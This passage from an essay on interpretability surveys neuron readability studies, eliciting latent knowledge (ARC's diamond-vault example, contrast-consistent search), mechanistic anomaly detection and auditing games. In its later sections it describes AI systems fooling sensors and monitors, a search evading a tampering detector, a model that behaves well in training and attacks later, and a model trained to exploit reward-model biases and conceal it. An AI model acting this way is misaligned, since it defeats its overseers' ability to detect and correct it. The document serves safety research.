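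Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Superposition requires that recovery. Storing the triangle's three features in two dimensions was worthwhile only because the dot products could recover them. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers the car from the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

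He blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. When he first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He has since trained versions of the same size, on the same data, with newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for specific kinds.

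The size comparison is Cammarata's strongest evidence, because superposition predicts that smaller networks will have more neurons that mix unrelated features. The improved architecture is weaker evidence because it produces a different network. It shows that a network of that size could avoid these mixtures, but not what caused them in the original. To explain the cause, Cammarata relies on retraining the original design and watching its least legible neurons develop. He says they came to respond to additional features that were reasonable and closely related to the ones they already detected.

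*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports contrary evidence from an experiment on how a narrow "student" network represents the neurons of a "teacher". By a lenient criterion, the student represented about as many teacher neurons in superposition as it copied directly. But the criterion wasn't very good at identifying represented neurons. The student's neurons could predict 62% of the variance in a typical teacher neuron classed as superposed, and 53% for neurons classed as neither superposed nor copied.

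### One main job

Cammarata's figures for language models concern poles, the two signs of a neuron's activation. In the models he discusses, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. One sum first passes through a function similar to ReLU, which acts as a gate, while the other can be positive or negative. When the gate is open, the neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, and different inputs may trigger each.

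In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

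Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as a precise measurement. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Errors can also make neurons look less readable than they are. An automated tool listed unrelated functions for a neuron about the Titanic, but the tool looked only at earlier words, and the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

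He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron detects one thing early in training and then adds related things, each of which can lead to more, as a tree branch grows offshoots. For example, a neuron that began with the letters "iy" later picked up "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. This explanation could be too flexible, or in Deutsch's terms easy to vary, because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two topics. But it also predicts the order in which a neuron adds the things it detects, which researchers can check by watching a network train. If a neuron detected "do it yourself" long before "diy", that would be evidence against this explanation of that neuron.

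### How demanding the tests are

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results are not a direct test of the 90% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its MLP blocks consist of many smaller blocks called experts. A component called a router selects a few experts for each token.

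**Sparsity.** When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the loss was 2 before the change, it rose by 0.058, so the probability assigned to the right token was typically about 6% lower than before.

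That change is small on average, but the damage could be concentrated in a few tokens. If all of it fell on one token in 200, the loss on those tokens could rise by 11.6, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to less than one in 200,000. The test also selects neurons by their activations, so it doesn't show in advance which ones will matter for a given text.

For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, meaning distinct computational roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. This goes further than listing the texts that activate a neuron, because it covers some of what Machamer, Darden and Craver call activities as well as the entities.

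AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. In a detection test, another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95% accuracy. The test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron fires on Colorado, the description "places in the western United States" would do well against random passages, even though it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on passages about Utah.

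Even a 5% error rate can be high when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires on one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, there will be about 50 incorrect predictions of firing for every correct one.

Simulation is a harder test, which uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The researchers measured how much ablating a neuron damaged the model's predictions, and how much of this damage the simulated activations could undo. The simulated activations undid 73% of the restorable damage. This is much better evidence than detection, because the description has to be accurate enough for simulated activations to partly replace the real ones.

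However, the percentage is relative to the most that could be recovered. Suppose switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that increase could be reversed. Recovering 73% of 0.08 would leave about 42% of the original increase. The test also covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active.

Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard with a wrong description, but not with an incomplete one. For example, one neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. A passage full of Colorado place names might activate it more strongly than anything in the corpus without revealing its response to tornadoes.

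### What a neuron adds to the output

We can know what makes a neuron fire without knowing what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add to the residual stream.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", which the automated description of its inputs doesn't mention.

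To read what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. Here the inputs are the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the outputs are the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The lens uses the average of these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

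J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

To read a vector, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale it, and compare the result with the model's output weights for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. Researchers average over prompts because a vector's effect in a single prompt mixes its general tendency with how the model uses it in that prompt.

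For example, suppose a stream has two dimensions, a neuron adds (0, 1), and the output weights are (1, 0) for "John" and (0, 1) for "blue". Reading the vector directly would suggest "blue". But if later layers swap the two dimensions on average, J turns the vector into (1, 0), and the lens correctly gives "John".

The lens has several limitations:

- It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although there are extensions for longer phrases.
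- Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. In later layers, as Barez and colleagues note, they collapse towards the model's output.
- Some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that computes separate Jacobians for clusters of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

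*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the lens useful but limited and recommends it for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one job, because it only concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion. The count could miss a second contribution that has no single-token name, or one whose effects vary so much between contexts that they average out.

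They also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be readable, although each neuron's description is less informative about what the model will answer.

Finally, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This helps anyone who wants to read neurons, but it also makes superposition hard to dismiss altogether. A large model can have hundreds of times as many neurons as its residual stream has dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If even a small fraction of the neurons add distinct concepts, and those concepts keep their directions from layer to layer, the residual stream has to represent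 more concepts than it has dimensions, which is the usual definition of superposition.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. Cammarata may be right that neurons don't group unrelated things arbitrarily, but the residual stream that connects them could still represent more features than it has dimensions.

### Larger models need more neurons

The sparsity of one model isn't enough to estimate how much work it would take to explain a larger one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell,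 so larger models needed more neurons per token.

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that contribute to a single token would take almost 800 hours at ten seconds each. Every description could still be clear and correct, so this doesn't refute Cammarata. Larger models also store more knowledge, so it isn't surprising that they use more neurons. And because larger models usually start with a lower loss, a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute increase, which may account for part of the trend. Still, the result is evidence against the idea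 that readable neurons would make a large model's behaviour easy to follow.

inneratom-ai also pointed out that the headline sparsity figure leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert, which is active on every token whatever the router selects. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. A fairer method is to rank all the active neurons together, and the model then needs 12% to stay within the same limit on loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than 7.8% suggests.

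A router can also make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will fire mostly on legal words even if they aren't especially selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

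### What the critics dispute

According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, MIT Technology Review quoted several researchers who doubted the essay's importance. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

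These comments came before the November studies. Potts called the work a hunch, which is harder to defend now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements. But his other point, that the underlying problems are no easier, doesn't depend on whether neurons are readable.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are estimates of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A rough count shows how a neuron could be readable and still mostly unexplained. In a model 10,000 dimensions wide, a neuron that multiplies two weighted sums has about 30,000 weights (10,000 for each sum and 10,000 for its output vector), or 480,000 bits if each weight takes 16 bits. A thirty-word description contains perhaps 300 bits, about 0.06% as much. Many of the remaining bits probably make no difference to what the model does, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, and Hilton may have had another measure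 in mind. But his view is worth taking seriously, because ARC decoded five of the sixteen neurons in one small AlgZoo network and still couldn't deduce the network's accuracy.

Cammarata responded that some people had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Whether readable neurons amount to an understood network depends on the answer.

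### From descriptions to predictions

Suppose someone had a correct description of every neuron in a language model, including what makes it fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They could predict which neurons would fire strongly on a familiar kind of text, and roughly what would happen if one were removed. They would also know where to look for the cause of an odd output. Neurons have already helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, as Shone and Dunlap report in the second part of their study.

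For narrow behaviours, readable neurons might be most of what people need. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) notes that, for explaining how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, circuits built from neurons can be about as sparse and faithful as those built from SAE latents.

Predicting the model's output in general is much harder, because correct descriptions of the neurons in words don't determine what the network computes, even when there are only two neurons. In the toy network that returns the larger of two numbers, neuron 2 fires when the second number is larger and raises the output. This description would still be correct if the neuron added only half as much to the stream, but the output for 3 and 5 would then be 4.5 instead of 5.

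When many neurons contribute to an output, small inaccuracies in their descriptions can lead to a wrong prediction of that output. For example, according to their descriptions, 310 neurons might each add 0.1 to the score for "yes" and 290 might each add 0.1 to the score for "no". "Yes" would then lead by 2, which gives it a probability of 88% if these are the only two options. If each description is off by about 10% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the lead typically changes by about 0.24. But if all 310 contributions to "yes" are 10% weaker than described, "no" leads by 1.1 and the prediction based on the descriptions is wrong. The reliability of the prediction therefore depends on whether the errors are related as well as on their size, and tests on single neurons can't establish whether they are related.

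Adding more detail would fix these errors, but a description precise enough to settle every close case might do little more than restate the weights. Jonas and Kording could describe each transistor on their microprocessor exactly, but their experiments didn't reveal how it ran a game.

The descriptions would also leave out the attention modules, which have no MLP neurons. Like the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally", a catalogue of neurons could include one that promotes "Sally" without explaining how the model picked that name out of the text.

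Descriptions of neurons may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because researchers derive them from text they already have. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues for judging a theory by its predictions in new situations, and suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Testing on unfamiliar inputs matters most for rare failures, because a neuron may have a second mode that no text in the corpus triggers. Its description could then pass every test on ordinary text and still omit the mode an auditor is looking for.

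Completeness is therefore a separate property from readability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* measured both in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Explanations based on neurons did worse on both than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata could reasonably blame AlexNet's age, since he thinks newer architectures have cleaner neurons. But testing that reply would require measuring how complete neuron-based explanations are in those architectures, as well as how easily people can name the neurons.

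A more direct test would be to simulate all of a model's neurons from their descriptions at once, leave attention unchanged, and measure how well the model still works. This is close to Lazebnik's requirement that a description be good enough to build a replacement part. Recovering 73% of the restorable damage from one neuron is a start, but it doesn't show whether the errors would cancel or add up across hundreds of thousands of neurons. If they cancelled even on unusual inputs, the descriptions would capture most of what the MLP blocks do, but if they added up, people could be unable to predict what the network does even with every neuron readable.

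## What it would take to elicit what a model knows

An auditor may only need to learn one thing that a model knows but that isn't in its output, such as whether the code it just wrote contains a vulnerability. The auditor might then not need to predict everything the model does, and could need much less than a full explanation of the network, but that depends on what counts as knowing something.

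### Decodable, used and believed

By the weakest standard, a model knows something if a probe can decode it from the activations. Suppose a small network scores loan applicants. Its residual stream holds each applicant's income and debts, in thousands, and age, for example (40, 15, 62). Its output weights are (1, −1, 0), so the score is 40 − 15 = 25. A probe can read the age perfectly from the third entry, but the network doesn't use it, so changing 62 to 30 leaves the score at 25.

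What can be decoded also depends on the probe, since a powerful one could compute whether the income is a prime number even though the network never does.

A stricter standard requires that the model use the information, so that changing it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues include this requirement in their account of features. They also ask what makes an internal pattern represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. If a network has only seen real cats, everything it has done so far may fit "cat" and "cat-shaped thing" equally well.

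A model can also use information without treating it as true. To continue a story about someone who thinks the earth is flat, a language model has to represent that opinion and use it to write the dialogue. The opinion would function as the model's own belief only if it also guided unrelated tasks, such as estimating the length of a flight, and changed in response to contrary evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, set the debate aside. They care that something in the weights makes a model's predictions consistently successful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, offer a practical test. If a model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened, it very probably knows that its answer is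 wrong. They add that the model must understand the question and that the answer must be clearly wrong.

### The diamond in the vault

Their report, written for ARC, gave the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) its name. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In their thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. It works as follows:

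1. A predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. More cameras would help only until the search found a sequence that fooled them all. However, the predictor can't get the video right without taking the fake or the picture into account, so information about the tampering is somewhere in its activations and affects its output.

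Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope that it stays honest elsewhere. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video, and answers with that.

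| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief covers the camera with an obvious photograph | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect-looking fake | Gone | In the room |

Only the last row distinguishes the human simulator from the honest reporter, and nobody can label such cases reliably. Labeling mistakes also give the human simulator an advantage in training. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly honest reporter matches 990.

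*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't claim that training would produce the human simulator, and it considers it plausible at first sight that translation is the more natural solution. But it seeks a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any strategy if it can describe a coherent scenario where that strategy fails.

An obvious remedy is to get better labels, for example by having the person who planned a theft label the video, since they know what happened even if other viewers are fooled. A reporter could still match these labels by simulating an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a human might think of, and it would then miss tricks that rely on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but acquiring knowledge by training a predictor may take far fewer resources than explaining it to people. A more speculative strategy is to search directly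 for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, but this model might not contain anything people recognise as a diamond, a difficulty called ontology mismatch.

They also consider penalties that would make the human simulator less attractive to training:

- **Complexity.** A translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows as the predictor gets more complicated, and the model of human reasoning doesn't, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator.
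- **Computation time.** A translator can reuse the predictor's work instead of reasoning from scratch. The authors think this is more hopeful, but it requires training examples that are hard enough for the saved work to matter, and they don't know how to guarantee that.
- **Inconsistency.** Two thefts might be nearly identical except that one leaves a visible clue. A simulator would report only that one, which should look suspicious. But a reporter could also learn to make its answers look consistent with each other.

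### Reading the answer from a list of features

A readable list of features seems to offer a way around the reporter. Suppose that an auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the predictor's activations and finds a latent named "the diamond is missing". The auditor could simply check whether it is active. This works if three premises hold:

1. The predictor's knowledge about the diamond is a feature, or a small number of them.
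2. People can find the feature without trusting the predictor's answers.
3. They can recognise it as the one they want.

The results on SAEs make the first premise plausible for familiar concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The premise is less safe for a predictor that represents the world in other terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that stores what is at each point in space, so the diamond's location depends on many stored values together. In another of their examples, the diamond is in the room if two particular values are equal. No single latent can detect that from the values themselves. If the two values are (1, 1), any weighted sum of them is halfway between the sums for (0, 2) and (2, 0), so a latent that is active on the equal pair must also be active on at least one of the unequal pairs. An SAE could represent the equality only if the predictor had already computed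 it as a separate quantity.

Other knowledge may have no human counterpart. A model might make accurate long-term predictions about a society using principles that don't involve what any individual wants or believes. An auditor could find latents for those principles and not know how to label them.

This approach is strongest on the second premise, because SAEs learn from activations, which a model always has, even when it gives a false answer. The approach is weaker at naming latents, because the evidence for a latent's name comes from cases that someone can judge. The auditor will have named a latent "the diamond is missing" using thefts that people can see.

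Missing latents and absorption also make an inactive latent poor evidence that the diamond is safe, and the search procedure would make this worse. Suppose the latent detects 97 of 100 kinds of tampering, and the building's AI rejects any plan that activates it. The only tampering plans left are those that use the other three kinds, and the search will find them if their videos look good enough. A latent that is useful for occasional audits may therefore fail as a filter.

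The third premise is the hardest to defend, because the two reporters can reappear as two latents. One could track whether the diamond is missing, and the other whether a person watching would think so. Both would be active on the same inputs in every case people can label, so a language model asked to name them might reasonably give them the same name.

Interventions could help separate them. Raising the first latent should make the predicted video show an empty pedestal, while raising the second should mainly affect predictions about how people react. This is good evidence if it works, and it doesn't require anyone to know the truth in a hard case. But the predictor may have no output that separates the two cleanly, and a latent that passes this test on ordinary inputs could behave differently when the tampering is new.

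Christiano and colleagues tried to penalise the human simulator using the order in which the predictor computes the diamond's location and a viewer's opinion, but they found a counterexample. They expected the location to come early, since the video depends on it, and the opinion to come only after the video. In the counterexample, a skilled robber first tampers with the camera, and then steals the diamond only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. The predictor can therefore establish that nobody will notice a theft before it establishes whether there will be one.

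### Contrast-consistent search

If a model has a feature that represents whether statements are true, that feature should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Few other features seem likely to do this, so the pattern might be a way to recognise the right one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels.

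They took a set of yes-or-no questions and wrote out each one twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded a language model's activations on both versions. From each "yes" activation they subtracted the average of all the "yes" activations, and did the same for "no", so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the last word. They then trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. If p₊ is the probability for the "yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "no" version, the loss for a question is

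[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second penalizes always assigning 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the right labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the longer prompt may just have confused the model, which weakens the evidence that it knew better than it answered.

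"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" states two requirements for its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). The model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and it must actually do so when it reads the statement. The paper did not test CCS on models that lie.

Farquhar and colleagues then proved that the loss can't single out knowledge. For any property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question, so this probe has a perfect loss. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express most of them, and training might not find them.

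Their experiments showed that training does find some of them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and a substantial number of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt reported that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

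The researchers point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, so these probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. That explanation is harder to apply to another experiment, where the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't state her answer to the final question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given on those texts, although two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

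Probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right information. The problem was recognising it, which is the third premise. Even when CCS worked, logical consistency seems to have contributed little, because a standard method that looks only for the direction of greatest variation made similar predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has so few truth-like features that people could list them all and pick out the right one. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more laws of logic to the loss may not help. Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because they record what people know, and nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows.

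Later work has improved on CCS without removing this difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question and assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, describes an algorithm that does about as well as training on human labels at spotting common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging helpfulness. A chat assistant trained with it also beat one trained similarly with human supervision. This is a much stronger practical result than CCS achieved. But people can judge answers on all of these tasks, so what people would say rarely differs from what is true, and the results can't establish which of the two the algorithm would elicit when they do differ.

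### Asking whether the usual explanation still holds

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved nearly all of its work on ELK to an approach that doesn't require anyone to recognise a feature. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether a model has produced an output for the usual reason. Researchers would collect situations in which the diamond looks safe and is, and find an explanation of why the predictor predicts an image of a diamond in them. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to an image of a diamond, they would test whether this explanation accounts for that image.

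If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the image stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the usual explanation no longer applies. The human simulator goes wrong in cases like this, and detecting them doesn't require naming anything inside the predictor. The explanation could be as unreadable as the ones behind ARC's mechanistic estimates. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method should flag an input only when the model handles it in an unusual way, even if the input looks normal.

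In practice there would be many usual reasons, and the trusted examples might include a little undetected tampering. An invented breakdown shows how the proposal deals with this:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| A lock stops the thief | 4.8% |
| A security drone stops the thief | 0.1% |
| Someone fools the camera | 0.1% |

Suppose researchers can't tell which reasons are bad, but are confident bad ones account for at most 0.2% of the examples. They then treat any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of the examples as possibly the complete set of good ones. A new plan passes only if every such set explains it. A plan that relies on the lock passes, because no set can reach 99.8% without the lock. A plan that fools the camera fails because a set can leave that reason out, but unfortunately a plan that relies on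 the drone fails too.

False alarms like this would be a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to find better defences than people can. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because the diamond is still there, and this is also why they agree when a lock or a drone stops a thief. If a thief fools both sensors, they agree because of the tampering instead. The usual explanation of their agreement therefore covers new ways of protecting the diamond but not new ways of faking its presence. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

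ARC also hoped to catch models that behave well in training and attack people later. This seems harder. Such a model might behave well and later attack in pursuit of the same long-term goal, in which case its reason hasn't changed. Whether this method would detect the attack depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between reasons, and nobody has said how to choose that level of detail.

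Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. They scored each detector by the probability that it rated a Bob question as more anomalous than an Alice question, where 0.5 is chance.

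No detector worked on every model and task. The best detectors scored close to 1 on arithmetic, but results on other subjects varied a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B, detectors averaged 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, even though the model had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

Using SAE latents made almost no difference. Counting the latents that had never been active on trusted questions scored 0.737 on average for Llama, compared with 0.741 for a standard measure of how far the activations were from normal. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The SAEs came from the models before the extra training, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but these results give no sign that splitting activations into latents reveals anomalies that can't be found in the raw activations.

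These experiments are a weak test of ARC's proposal, because most of the detectors measured how unusual the activations were and didn't check any explanation. Some detectors came a little closer to the proposal by estimating how much each part of the model contributed to its answer. These did worse overall but sometimes beat chance where the activation-based detectors didn't, so they may have been detecting something different.

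A proper test would require a definition of "the usual reason", and in 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now lists it as an optional part of its plan. Without it, the main plan faces a version of the ELK problem. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using a mechanistic estimator to estimate the probability that people investigating an incident would find something that looked terribly wrong. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could do so without investigators noticing. The question is about what people would conclude, which is also what the human simulator reports. Christiano would make the imagined investigation as thorough as possible, with every AI shut down first, and thinks that reliable answers to such questions would be most of what ARC needs.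 He accepts that this is far from foolproof, and that ARC will eventually need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe.

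## Experiments in drawing out a model's hidden knowledge

Researchers can't tell whether a method has elicited the correct answer from a model unless they know the answer themselves. They therefore train a model to hold a secret or hidden aim that they have chosen, and then test whether an auditor can find it.

### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced an auditing game that uses a model whose hidden aim is to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. A reward model is a network that grades another model's answers during training, in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of the game with a model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of that model's training included invented documents about a fictitious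 Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor must show that the model knows these biases have been documented and is exploiting them.

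Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that AI agents uncovered a model's planted goal. But sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to have helped mainly by giving the agents access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked as a search engine for the training data. If a latent activates most strongly on passages about the Oxford study, an auditor who reads those passages learns the secret from the text itself.

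Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the audit again with a different agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. Adding the SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate, whichever other tools the agent had. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Plain search of the training data worked well, particularly when there was less data to search. Agents that could search only the first-stage text searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could also search the second-stage data spent most of their time there, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to start there.

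In this game, SAEs added little to a search of the training data. Search was unusually powerful because the training text explicitly described the biases the model was exploiting. If a model developed an aim from rewards alone, no such text would exist, and an auditor would need a tool that works without it. The SAE trained on generic text did not work without it.

### Secrets that a model denies having

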